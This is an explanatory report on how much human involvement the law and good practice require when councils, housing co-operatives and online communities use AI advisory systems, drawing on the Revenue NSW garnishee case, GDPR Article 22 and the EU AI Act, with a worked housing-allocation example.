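# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI in community governance: which decisions to reserve to people and how to enforce the limits

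## Community bodies, their decisions and the AI that advises them

Community governance is decision-making on behalf of people who share a place, a building or an online space. A community body is a group with the authority to make those decisions. A town council, for example, grants planning permission and sets a budget. The board of a housing co-operative, which its residents own or control together, admits members and chooses which roofs to repair first. On some forums, elected moderators remove posts and ban users. Residents' associations and members' meetings are also community bodies.

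Many community bodies now take advice from AI. An advisory system is an AI system that informs a decision by ranking, scoring, summarising, drafting or recommending, but has no authority to make it. Under a human-in-the-loop requirement, the system's advice can take effect only through a person. Some rules go further and reserve a decision, so that only named people or a community body may make it, whatever advice they receive. The protection that either kind of rule gives depends on the stage at which the person is involved and what they can change at that stage.

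### How local government uses AI today

Councils use AI mostly for office work. The best count for England is *State of the Sector* (2025), a survey run by the Local Government Association, the councils' own membership body, from December 2024 to February 2025. Of the 104 councils in the results, 95 per cent were using or exploring AI, though 52 per cent said they were at the beginning. Of those using or exploring it, 83 per cent had taken up generative AI, which produces text or images, but only 20 per cent had taken up predictive AI, which forecasts an outcome for a person or assigns people to a service. Predictive AI matters most here because its output comes closest to being a decision about somebody.

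The 104 councils are a third of all English councils, and the association warns against treating the results as representative. The results also combine two rounds. In 2024, 74 councils answered the original survey. In the second round, 58 per cent of them updated their answers and 30 new councils joined, so roughly 31 of the 104 answers date from 2024. The tools have spread fast since then, so the percentages for late 2026 are probably higher.

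*AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026), a more recent report from the University of Birmingham, draws on 101 published case studies and interviews with 35 people from 22 organisations. Generative AI was again the largest category, with 30 cases, and the most common uses were note-taking, transcription and translation. Fenning found little robust quantitative evidence of results. The efficiency gains looked most convincing where an officer could easily check the output. Where checking takes too much work, or a mistake would do too much harm, the need for supervision limits what councils can use AI for. The case studies include pilots and plans as well as working systems, and cover only what councils chose to publish.

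Less is known about smaller bodies. Berlin (2026) notes in *'It's not foolproof'* that data on smaller cities is scarce, and gives the example of Centralia, a town that advertised a public meeting with a flyer containing AI-altered images. Neither of the English studies covers housing co-operatives or residents' associations.

Nashville, Tennessee, has documented its use of AI better than most cities. Its public algorithm register, a list of the automated systems the government uses, held 24 tools on 1 July 2026. Two days later the city doubled its AI policy from four pages to eight and added a section on human review. A reporter for the Nashville Scene, a local weekly, then obtained ten days of the prompts that the 48 people in the mayor's office had typed into Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Most were requests to make an email more professional or summarise a document. One person asked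 whether a message sounded "too sassy". These uses are mundane and somewhat reassuring, but since June 2026 the city's policy has been to delete archived prompts after ten days, so anyone who questions a decision a month later cannot use the archive to find out what an official asked the assistant beforehand.

### A fictional housing committee

In this hypothetical example, a committee of seven residents decides who gets the homes that fall vacant on a large estate. Each year it receives 1,200 applications for 60 homes. An AI system checks every application against the allocation policy and recommends accepting 960 as eligible and refusing 240. Of the 240 recommended refusals, 60 are wrong because the applicants qualify. The system then ranks the eligible applicants, and the committee offers homes from the top of the list. The system also summarises 900 comments from residents about the policy.

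The system errs on only 5 per cent of all applications but on a quarter of its refusals, a much less tolerable rate. These figures leave out any errors among the 960 acceptances. With the mistakes corrected, 1,020 people would qualify. If the wrongly refused had the same chance as everyone else who qualified, three or four of them would have got a home that year (60 × 60 ÷ 1,020 ≈ 3.5). The ranking matters at least as much as the eligibility check, since it separates the 60 applicants who get a home from the 900 others who also passed.

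### One allocation from agenda to appeal

AI already helps set the committee's agenda, well before any vote. Lepone (2026), in *New AI tool could help councils flag risks in social housing*, reports that authorities in Cambridge are developing a predictive tool to guide maintenance for social tenants. Such a tool affects which homes come up for discussion. Fenning's report describes voice bots in the London boroughs of Richmond and Wandsworth that ring residents on a waiting list for support to check on their status. If the housing committee used similar bots, an applicant who hung up might go forward with an out-of-date file.

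*Evidence* comes next. Fenning lists AI summaries of the responses to a local plan consultation in Greater Cambridge, which is the same task as condensing the committee's 900 comments. Members who read two pages instead of 900 comments save days of work, but they learn only what the summary includes.

At the *options* stage, AI drafts and criticises. One of Fenning's interviewees had seen two or three councils use an AI agent to review business cases before they reached the board. The best agents could respond as a director, an IT architect or a customer. Drafting, however, involves policy choices. *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies*, a UNC School of Government guide for local governments, gives the example of asking ChatGPT to write an AI policy for a North Carolina local government. The draft had 28 sections and included judgments about what to prohibit, what to authorise and how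 risky each use was. A council that adopted it with light edits would have taken those positions without debating them.

Governments most often reserve the *decision* itself for people. Metro Nashville tells residents in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that AI may analyse data and make recommendations, but that staff do not let it make "actionable decisions" such as approving a job application. In the housing committee, the decision happens at the meeting where seven people vote on the refusals and the offers.

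*Execution* comes next, when letters go out, somebody signs a tenancy and money moves. It should have its own rule, because software with access to the letter template can refuse 240 people even if nobody has voted. Lexington, Kentucky, has such a rule in its AI policy, which a council committee reviewed in June 2026 (McGary, 2026, *Lexington council members review city’s AI work policies*). Employees may use AI for drafting, research and data analysis, but they may not let it approve transactions on its own (lexingtonky.news, *Lexington council reviews AI policy amid privacy concerns*).

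The last stage is *appeal*, when a refused applicant asks for another look. Large online platforms have moved much of their human judgment to this stage. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholarship, explains that the first ruling on a post may be automated and that the EU's Digital Services Act requires qualified staff only afterwards. If the housing committee copied that arrangement, each of the 60 wrong refusals would stand unless the applicant complained.

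### In, on and out of the loop

With a human *in the loop*, a person must act before an AI output takes effect. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With people *out of the loop*, the system runs without either safeguard. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same terms and includes a case in which a person on the loop had almost no time to step in. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel, expected to take over if needed. The car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact. Housing decisions allow more time, but a committee has a similar problem if its system posts refusal letters overnight and members read the log at their monthly meeting, because they can object only after the letters have arrived.

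It also matters who handles the work first. An escalating system handles cases itself and passes the hard ones to a person, while an assisting system helps a person who handles every case. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, compare a video recommender, which takes corrections from people but chooses what to show, with a program that reminds a doctor about a patient's diabetes when she prescribes steroids. The doctor could treat the patient without the program. Somewhat confusingly, they use "human-in-the-loop" for systems where the AI is in charge and call the doctor's arrangement "AI-in-the-loop". On the definition given above, an escalating system has a person in the loop only for the cases it passes on.

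A high volume of decisions pushes communities towards escalation. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, starts from the problem that assistance does not scale when a person has to make each decision, and tests delegating some of the decisions to AI instead. Escalation relies on the system handing cases to a person when it should, and the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions, lists this among assumptions that often fail. A system can register high uncertainty and still continue if nobody has built in a way for it to stop and call someone. It can also be wrong with high confidence. If the 60 mistaken refusals have high confidence scores, an escalating system sends the letters without any committee member seeing the files.

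Assisting systems can miss things too, as a planning tool now on trial at four UK authorities shows. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes software that finds personal information in planning documents before publication. It lists what it finds, and an officer confirms each redaction. In controlled tests before the pilot, the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35, and users accepted 92 per cent of suggestions. The software caught 96 per cent of the personal details. The other 4 per cent are missing from the list, so an officer who checks only the list will publish them.

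A system may also move out of the category where it started. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) says that early-stage systems often begin as assistants, and that the boundary between categories becomes harder to set as the software takes on longer chains of work. A committee that approved an assistant in the spring could have an escalating system by the autumn without voting on the change.

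### What the person can change

Even where a person must act before anything happens, the act may have almost no effect on the result. Chiodo and colleagues test for this using an idea from computability theory, the mathematical study of what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out. They model the software as a machine that can pause and put a question to an "oracle", an outside source whose answer it has to use. Here the oracle is a person. A question counts as a *real query* only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. The power to halt the whole process doesn't count.

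In *trivial monitoring*, the software *T* makes no real queries to the person's judgment *f* about an application *x*. The result is always *T(x)*, unless the person stops the software and there is no result. If the housing system presents its 240 refusals as a single batch, which the chair can only release or hold back, she cannot block the 60 wrong refusals without also blocking the 180 right ones. She also cannot turn any refusal into an acceptance.

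An *endpoint action* has exactly one real query, at the end. The software prepares the material and the person's answer is the result, *f(T(x))*, which mathematicians call a many-one reduction. A committee member who opens each file and chooses "accept" or "refuse" is in this position. In principle she could correct all 60 errors, but she works from what the software shows her. If it misread a payslip and shows her only the resulting income figure, the file will look sound.

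*Involved interaction* means several real queries, with no number fixed in advance, where each answer feeds into the next step (a Turing reduction). For example, the software might ask whether a child who stays half the week counts towards the number of bedrooms. The answer affects which homes the family qualifies for, and so what the software needs to ask next.

A person who clicks "reject" is making a real query if the click turns a refusal into an acceptance, but she is only monitoring if it leaves the application undecided, however often she clicks. Anyone judging such a system can start by checking what happens to an application after somebody clicks "reject".

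Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it lets more of the person's values shape the result, and because the person learns something from each question about what the software is doing. It also makes large choices manageable, since twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one option from 2²⁰, a little over a million, and nobody could choose from a list that long. They acknowledge that their case is mostly theoretical and that the approach has drawbacks. Long exchanges tire people, a stream of small questions can feel like control while barely changing the outcome, and when something goes wrong, it is harder to trace which answer caused it.

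Seven volunteers answering five questions on each of 1,200 applications would give 6,000 answers a year. Refusal is an endpoint action, and opening all 240 recommended refusals would mean about 34 files per member, a few evenings' work. It is less certain that the members would spot the 60 bad ones, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

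## What the law of delegation keeps with people

Before a community body decides what its AI may do, it has to find out who holds each power. A town council gets its powers from statute and a housing co-operative gets them from its rules, and both name a holder, such as the full council, the chief executive or a committee. *Delegation* means giving someone else the authority to exercise a power in their own right. *Discretion* is the legal or customary freedom to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances. Legislators wrote much of this law to divide work between elected members and officials. Little of it mentions machines, but it still rules out quite a lot of delegation to AI.

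### Decisions that councillors must make themselves

Ireland has one of the clearest lists. Under section 131 of the *Local Government Act, 2001* (Irish Statute Book, 2001), elected councillors must perform their "reserved functions" directly, by resolution at a meeting. The long schedule of these functions in the *Local Government Reform Act 2014* (Irish Statute Book, 2014) includes adopting the budget, setting the annual rate (a local property tax), borrowing money, and appointing or removing the chief executive. Councillors must also vote on much smaller matters, such as bye-laws for taxi stands and tree preservation orders.

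In New South Wales, section 377 of the Local Government Act 1993 lets a council delegate its functions to the general manager or to another person or body, except for those on a list. The list includes making a rate, fixing a fee, borrowing money, voting money for the council's works and services, and the power to delegate.

Western Australia has a similar list. In *Delegations, Authorisations and Acting Through* (2024), its Department of Local Government, Sport and Cultural Industries (DLGSC) gives councils a quick way to tell from the Act's wording which functions can be delegated. A function stays with the councillors if the Act gives it to the "council" or calls for a "resolution". If the Act names the "local government", the council may be able to delegate the function. If it names the "CEO", the chief executive can usually delegate it to an employee.

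Only councillors can make the decisions on these lists, so software can't make them either. A general manager in New South Wales can't fix a fee, so a pricing program used by the general manager can't fix one. The council could adopt a formula by resolution and use a program to calculate the fee, but a program that could change the formula would be fixing the fee. Councillors can still take advice from any source. A budget drafted by a chatbot becomes the council's budget when the members vote for it, even if they change little or nothing.

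A machine may not automatically make every decision these lists leave out, because the lists were meant to divide work between politicians and officials. They therefore tend to reserve large sums, general rules and senior appointments for politicians. Irish councillors, for example, adopt the scheme of priorities for letting council homes, while officials decide which family gets a particular home. Councillors must vote on a new taxi stand but not on who gets that home, even though losing it could hurt a family far more than a taxi stand would.

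### Delegating to a person and acting through one

If a task is not on the list, the next question is whether it involves discretion. DLGSC distinguishes delegation from what the Western Australian Act calls "acting through" another person. A delegate uses her own judgment and signs in her own name, while someone the council acts through only carries out the council's decisions.

DLGSC gives the example of a council that lets its chief executive call for tenders within certain cost limits. If the council has delegated the power, she can go ahead once she believes the limits are met, even if the councillors disagree. If the council is only acting through her, the councillors must first be satisfied that the limits are met. Certificates about whether a bar has its planning, building and health approvals require no judgment, because an employee just looks up the records and states what they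 show.

As worded, the Act doesn't let a council act through software, because it refers to acting through a "person". The rules around delegation also assume a human being. A delegate must record how and when she used the power and whom it affected. She must keep out of any matter in which she has an interest, and faces a fine of $10,000 or two years in prison if she doesn't. Software can keep the records, but the rules on interests and penalties make no sense when applied to it. An employee with power delegated by the chief executive can't delegate it to a colleague, and letting a program decide for her looks like the same breach.

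The reasoning behind "acting through" applies to software better than the wording does. Once the housing committee has voted on its 60 offers, printing the letters from a template requires no further decision by the employee or the software. The safest reading is that the employee performs the task, uses the software as a tool and answers for the result. The NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies in New South Wales, took much the same position in *The new machinery of government* (2021). A machine can't receive a delegation, because the law recognises only human beings and incorporated bodies as legal persons. An authorised person may use a machine to help, but nobody may fully automate a discretionary decision.

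The Ombudsman's report uses traffic lights to show what changes in law when a machine takes over an official's task. If a statute gives police officers the function of directing traffic and parliament replaces them with lights, that function disappears, even though people would say the lights now direct the traffic. Somebody else has a new function, which is to place the lights and keep them working. A council that automates a task also replaces one function with another, and it needs to know whether it has the legal power to do so. Australia's federal ombudsman has suggested that only specific legislation puts the authority to use machines beyond doubt. Katie Miller, a lawyer whom the NSW Ombudsman cites, suggests a possible alternative. Courts already accept that officials can act on a minister's behalf, and she argues that courts could extend this principle so that a human official answers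 for the software's actions.

The word "may" is the usual sign that a task involves discretion, and "if satisfied" is another, since it calls for somebody's judgment. But some yes-or-no questions also take judgment. An Australian tribunal member gave the example of whether a person is a "member of a couple", which requires a careful look at how two people live. The housing committee can check an applicant's age with simple arithmetic, but it needs judgment to decide whether a child who stays half the week belongs to the household, unless the policy has already settled that question.

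### The Revenue NSW case

The best-documented test of these ideas comes from Revenue NSW, the state's tax and debt agency, where several sets of lawyers had to work out what an official must do before a computer's choice counts as the official's own. Revenue NSW isn't a community body, and the program it used followed fixed rules, with no machine learning.

The case concerned garnishee orders for unpaid fines. These orders require a bank to hand over a debtor's money, and the agency does not specifically warn the debtor beforehand. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) explains that the fine has typically gone unpaid through at least three notices before an order is made. Under the state's Fines Act, the commissioner of fines or an authorised public servant "may" make an order, but "only if satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement.

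In 2010–11 the agency issued 6,905 orders. From January 2016 a program applied its rules to the agency's records, selected the people to pursue and sent the four biggest banks a file each night, without anyone approving the orders. The agency issued 1,517,748 orders in 2017–18 and more than 1.6 million the following year, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), which includes a statement of facts agreed with the agency. Those orders covered only about 237,548 people, because the program could try one bank after another until it found an account.

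Until August 2016 an order could empty a bank account, and some people found out when they couldn't pay for their groceries. The agency then told banks to leave a minimum balance. From September 2018 it also used a machine-learning model to exclude people likely to be vulnerable. These changes made the system less harsh, but still no person decided on the orders.

In December 2018 the Ombudsman suggested that the agency take legal advice. The agency took none, and in March 2019 it added a human sign-off instead. An officer now received one report for the day's batch, with a spreadsheet of the underlying data. The report had 11 traffic lights for conditions everybody on the list should meet and 16 for reasons to leave somebody out. The report for 23 March 2020 covered 7,386 people. If all the lights were green, the officer approved the file. The lights were almost always green, because they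 tested the list against the rules that had produced it. A red light pointed to a coding error or a mismatch between the two sets of rules, and staff would pull out the affected file and approve the rest.

A check like that would not help the housing committee. If its 60 wrong refusals came from misread applications, a second check based on the same readings would confirm them all.

The Ombudsman asked two barristers, James Emmett and Myles Pulsford, for an opinion, which they gave in October 2020. They considered the process before March 2019 unlawful, because no authorised person had reached the required state of satisfaction or exercised the discretion. Since then an authorised person had been issuing the orders, but the barristers doubted that the officers were really deciding anything. They advised that green lights alone were not enough reason to approve an order.

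Revenue NSW rewrote the report twice. In May 2021 it added statements about the legal conditions and five more lights. In March 2022 it added an explanation of every light and a box for the officer to tick to confirm that she was satisfied. In May 2023 Emmett, now working with Erin O'Connor Jardine, advised that this still fell short. Three months later the state's Solicitor General advised the agency that the system, as it had run since May 2022, complied with the Act.

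Both camps thought an official could decide many similar cases in one batch, but could not simply act on whatever the computer produced. They disagreed about how much she had to consider. Emmett thought she had to ask whether seizing property or placing a charge on land would be more suitable, and that she needed a reasonable basis for ignoring the files she hadn't opened. The Solicitor General found neither duty in the Act, but warned that a court might think it artificial to say that one person had applied her mind to thousands of people at once.

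In 2024 the NSW Ombudsman adopted the Solicitor General's reading, while noting that no court had ruled on it. He found the system contrary to law from January 2016 to March 2019. From then until March 2022 he called its use "wrong" but not unlawful, since he had no direct evidence of whether the officers were thinking about what they approved. He made no adverse finding about the later version. He did question the Solicitor General's partial reliance on the high volume of decisions. The volume was high because the agency had automated the work, so using it as evidence of what parliament meant in 1996 would be circular.

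Revenue NSW objected to comparisons with "robodebt", a federal scheme that sent welfare recipients false debt notices. The *Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston* pointed out that the people in the agency's system did owe the money. That makes a real difference to the harm done, but it doesn't answer the legal complaint about who had decided to take the money from their accounts. The NSW Government later said that the agency would carry out all of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including making sure that an officer sees any relevant submission from a debtor before issuing an order.

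A community body should be careful about copying the 2022 version. Batch approval depended on an unusual statute, under which enforcement is the expected outcome and the debtor has no right to advance notice. A committee with real freedom to choose between applicants has a much weaker case for deciding 240 refusals at once. The tick box mainly helps the agency in court, where a challenger would have to prove that the officer hadn't read or understood the report, and it isn't evidence that officers caught more mistakes.

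### Whether an unread letter is a decision

Revenue NSW had issued orders that nobody had decided to make. A similar problem arose in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia, 2018), but this time the citizen wanted the computer's output to stand. Mr Pintarich owed more than a million Australian dollars in tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter offering to settle for a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest. He paid on time, but the tax office then told him that he still owed the rest of the interest. An officer had typed some details into a system for producing bulk letters and hadn't read the letter before it went out.

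Two of the three judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. They said a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it, and here there was only the letter. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that an agency shouldn't be able to disown a letter that any reader would take for its decision. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

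The dissent looks stronger as computers send more letters. Some rights to challenge a public body depend on there being a "decision", and the NSW Ombudsman warned in 2021 that citizens could lose those rights if a machine's output doesn't count as one. An ombudsman can still investigate, because the job covers any kind of conduct. Parliament can solve the problem by attributing the computer's output to an official, as Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 does. Without such a provision, the majority's test creates a risk for anyone who relies on an automated letter. For example, a family might give up its old flat after the housing system sent an offer by mistake, then learn that, in law, no one had offered it a home.

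### Germany's rule on full automation

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities fully automate an administrative act, which is a binding ruling on an individual case, such as a permit or a refusal. A legal provision must allow the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, while a margin of assessment is room to judge whether a loosely worded condition is met, as when examiners grade a candidate.

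On this test, software could refuse an application because the applicant's income exceeds a fixed limit, if a law permitted the automation. It could not rank families by hardship if the authority had to weigh each family's situation. Other statutes can set different terms. For example, German tax offices may issue assessments automatically unless something about the case calls for an official. Towns also have to check their own federal state's procedure act, because the federal Act often doesn't apply to them. Data-protection law adds limits when the decision is about a person.

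Section 35a covers only *full* automation, and the Revenue NSW case illustrates the gap this leaves. If an official approves each refusal, the act is no longer fully automatic, and the question is again whether she decided anything or just clicked to approve it.

### Co-operatives, associations and online communities

Many community bodies fall outside local government acts. A housing co-operative or residents' association usually works under general law on co-operatives, associations or companies, and otherwise under its own rules.

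General law often settles who may hold office. Germany's Cooperatives Act requires the members of a co-operative's management and supervisory boards to be natural persons, meaning human beings. In New South Wales, an incorporated association needs a committee of at least three people, all aged 18 or over. The UK's Companies Act 2006, which covers many residents' management companies, requires only one director to be a natural person. It also requires directors to exercise independent judgment, so a human director who always votes as an AI system recommends may be in breach.

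Votes usually belong to members. In a German co-operative, each member normally has one vote, and a member who can't attend may appoint a proxy. An AI system that isn't a member has no vote, though members may ask it for advice.

These bodies are most exposed when they delegate. The UK's model articles for private companies, a standard set of rules that many adopt unchanged, let directors delegate their powers to any "person or committee" they think fit. Software isn't a person in law, but the company that sells it is. A residents' company could therefore hand its allocations to a managing agent whose program makes every choice, and it would still be delegating to a "person". A body that wants a human to decide should write "natural person" into its rules or name the office-holder, and say whether that person may delegate the task further.

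Online communities may have only their own constitution to limit delegation, and they have used that freedom differently. English Wikipedia lets some bots use administrator powers, such as blocking accounts, but whoever runs the bot must already be an administrator and answers for what it does. By contrast, the US state of Wyoming has since 2021 let a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that runs partly through programs on a blockchain, place at least some of its management in those programs. A community that wants to keep machines out of office, and has no statute that does so, has to say so in its written rules. If the housing committee's rules say that "the committee" allocates homes, the members have a good argument that the software can't. Their argument would be stronger if the rules also said who may approve the refusal letters.

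## Legal limits on automated decisions about individuals

Unlike the law of delegation, which concerns the body that holds a power, data protection law concerns the person whose information is being used. In Europe it therefore covers co-operatives and residents' associations as well as town councils. A housing committee that collects income details and medical letters from 1,200 applicants has to follow it whatever its legal form.

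### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes the right, so the housing committee breaks the law if it sends out an unlawful automated refusal, even if the applicant never complains.

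The prohibition applies only if three conditions are all met. First, there must be a *decision*. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court reads it broadly. One of the recitals, the explanatory notes that open the law, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A refusal letter from the committee is clearly a decision.

The decision must also be *based solely on automated processing*, which is harder to judge when a person has some part in it. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A chair who can only release or hold back the whole batch can't change individual decisions, so the refusals are probably still solely automated. If the members read the files and can overturn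 any refusal, the refusals probably aren't solely automated.

Finally, the decision must have a *legal or similarly significant effect*. If the law gives applicants a right to be considered for a home, wrongly ruling out an applicant affects that right. Even without such a right, losing the chance of a home is at least as serious as being turned down for credit online.

Article 22 has three exceptions, and the committee would struggle to use any of them:

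- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person. A tenancy is a contract, but it's hard to call automation necessary when seven volunteers could read the refusals in a few evenings.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards. The committee's own allocation policy isn't a law of that kind.
- The person has given explicit consent. Consent has to be free, and an applicant who must agree or lose the chance of a home has little freedom to say no.

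An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court requires any law that authorises automated decisions to provide the same rights. Article 22 adds stricter conditions for sensitive information, such as data about health or religion. Other articles give people a right to information about the logic involved.

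In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A committee that wants to use that exception should check whether the change has become law.

### When a score counts as the decision

*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA, was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete entries she thought were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made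 no decisions, because its clients chose whom to lend to.

The CJEU rejected that argument. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Since the score played a "determining role", the Court held that producing it was already an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to people in OQ's position because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it usually didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

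In the judgment, the court does not examine how much thought anyone at the bank gave to an application. A community body may therefore be wrong to believe that a final vote makes every earlier step merely advisory. If the housing committee bought eligibility scores from an outside company and refused nearly everyone with a low score, the company's scoring could be a decision under Article 22, even though seven people had voted.

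SCHUFA applies less directly if the committee runs the software itself. The Court was worried about a case with three parties, where neither the scorer nor the bank might be held responsible. A committee with its own system holds the data and makes the final decision, so a court would probably look mainly at what the members did with the recommendations.

The Court set no threshold for how much reliance is too much. If the committee approves all 240 recommended refusals, a negative result leads to refusal every time. If the members find and correct the 60 mistakes, it leads to refusal in 180 of the 240 cases, or 75 per cent, which is hard to describe as "almost all". The committee should keep a count of the refusals it changes. It should also be careful how it reports the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change. The 60 corrections are 25 per cent of the refusals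 but only 5 per cent of all 1,200 recommendations, and the lower figure makes the members look much more passive than they were.

The ranking may be a bigger legal problem than the eligibility check. If the committee always follows the ranking and offers its 60 homes to the top 60 names, the score determines who gets a home, and the other 900 eligible applicants have a fairly strong argument under the SCHUFA ruling.

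### The United Kingdom's rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), a note from the law firm Burges Salmon. The UK now allows solely automated decisions with significant effects unless a restriction applies, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions as the EU does.

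The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires an organisation that makes such decisions to provide safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

One restriction stops organisations from automating such decisions on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that the law approves in advance. The other will matter more in housing. It covers decisions based even partly on special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. To automate one of these decisions, an organisation needs explicit consent for all the personal data behind it, or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority. Housing applicants often send medical letters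 to show they need a ground-floor flat. Unless the committee can reliably separate files containing such letters from the rest, it should assume that the stricter rule covers its whole system.

For everything else, the main question is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The statute doesn't define meaningful involvement, but it requires anyone judging it to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, with Parliament's approval.

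The most detailed guidance so far on automated decision-making (ADM) is *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO expects a human reviewer to assess the decision while the outcome can still be affected, and to have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should understand how the system works and where it goes wrong, and consider the data behind the result. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

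These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough. If the housing committee checked a random 24 of its 240 refusals, the other 216 would still be solely automated. The guidance is also hard to reconcile with the kind of batch approval Revenue NSW used.

The draft's account of what a decision is has one weak point. The ICO says a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person isn't making a decision of its own, and gives the example of a shop that accepts certain payment cards. The committee might therefore argue that its software only applies the income limit in the allocation policy. Applicants whose payslips the software had misread would then lose the safeguards just when they needed them. The better view is that extracting an income from a pile of documents is an analysis of personal information, and so goes beyond applying a rule. The draft supports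 this by treating a lettings platform's assessment of people's letting history and payment behaviour as a decision. It also lists refusing housing support among decisions with a legal effect.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human *involvement* during the decision from human *intervention*, a review the person can ask for afterwards. If the committee involved its members properly, they would see all 60 wrong refusals before any letters went out, whereas fully automating the refusals and relying on intervention would show them only the cases of people who asked for a review.

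None of this guidance is final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the ICO's online advertising report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

Many organisations may already be breaching the limits on solely automated decisions without knowing it. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its main finding, that many employers using these tools were probably relying on solely automated decisions, and adds that they didn't realise this. The sample was small and the findings weren't about housing, but a volunteer committee is unlikely to know the law better than a personnel department.

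### The EU AI Act's oversight duty

While the GDPR regulates what an organisation does with personal data, the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and sets its strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, when the system is used by a public authority or on its behalf. A recital gives housing assistance as an example. If the council owns the estate and the committee allocates homes on the council's behalf, an AI system that checks eligibility is probably high-risk. This entry probably doesn't cover a private co-operative that picks its own tenants.

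Tools that help decide permit applications may also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, discusses bias in systems that are not high-risk and gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. Many town councils might want to buy such a tool.

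Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants that it is using AI to help decide about them.

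The oversight duty in Article 14 does not reserve any housing decision for a person. The article specifically requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two people must usually verify a match before anyone acts on it. The committee could perhaps satisfy Article 14 with a trained member who watches the refusals go out and can halt the system. That would put a human on the loop, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still prohibit the refusals unless an exception applied.

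The oversight duty doesn't yet apply to systems like the committee's. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets them out in full.

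The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for the Act, on how providers manage quality, came out only in October 2026. Another postponement is possible if the rest are also late.

The AI Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the committee's system is already running for the council and nobody redesigns it, it would recommend 640 refusals, 160 of them wrong, in the 32 months between those dates, before the oversight duty applied. The GDPR would cover those refusals throughout,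 so the AI Act's later deadline is not a reason for the committee to wait.

### Complaints about online moderation

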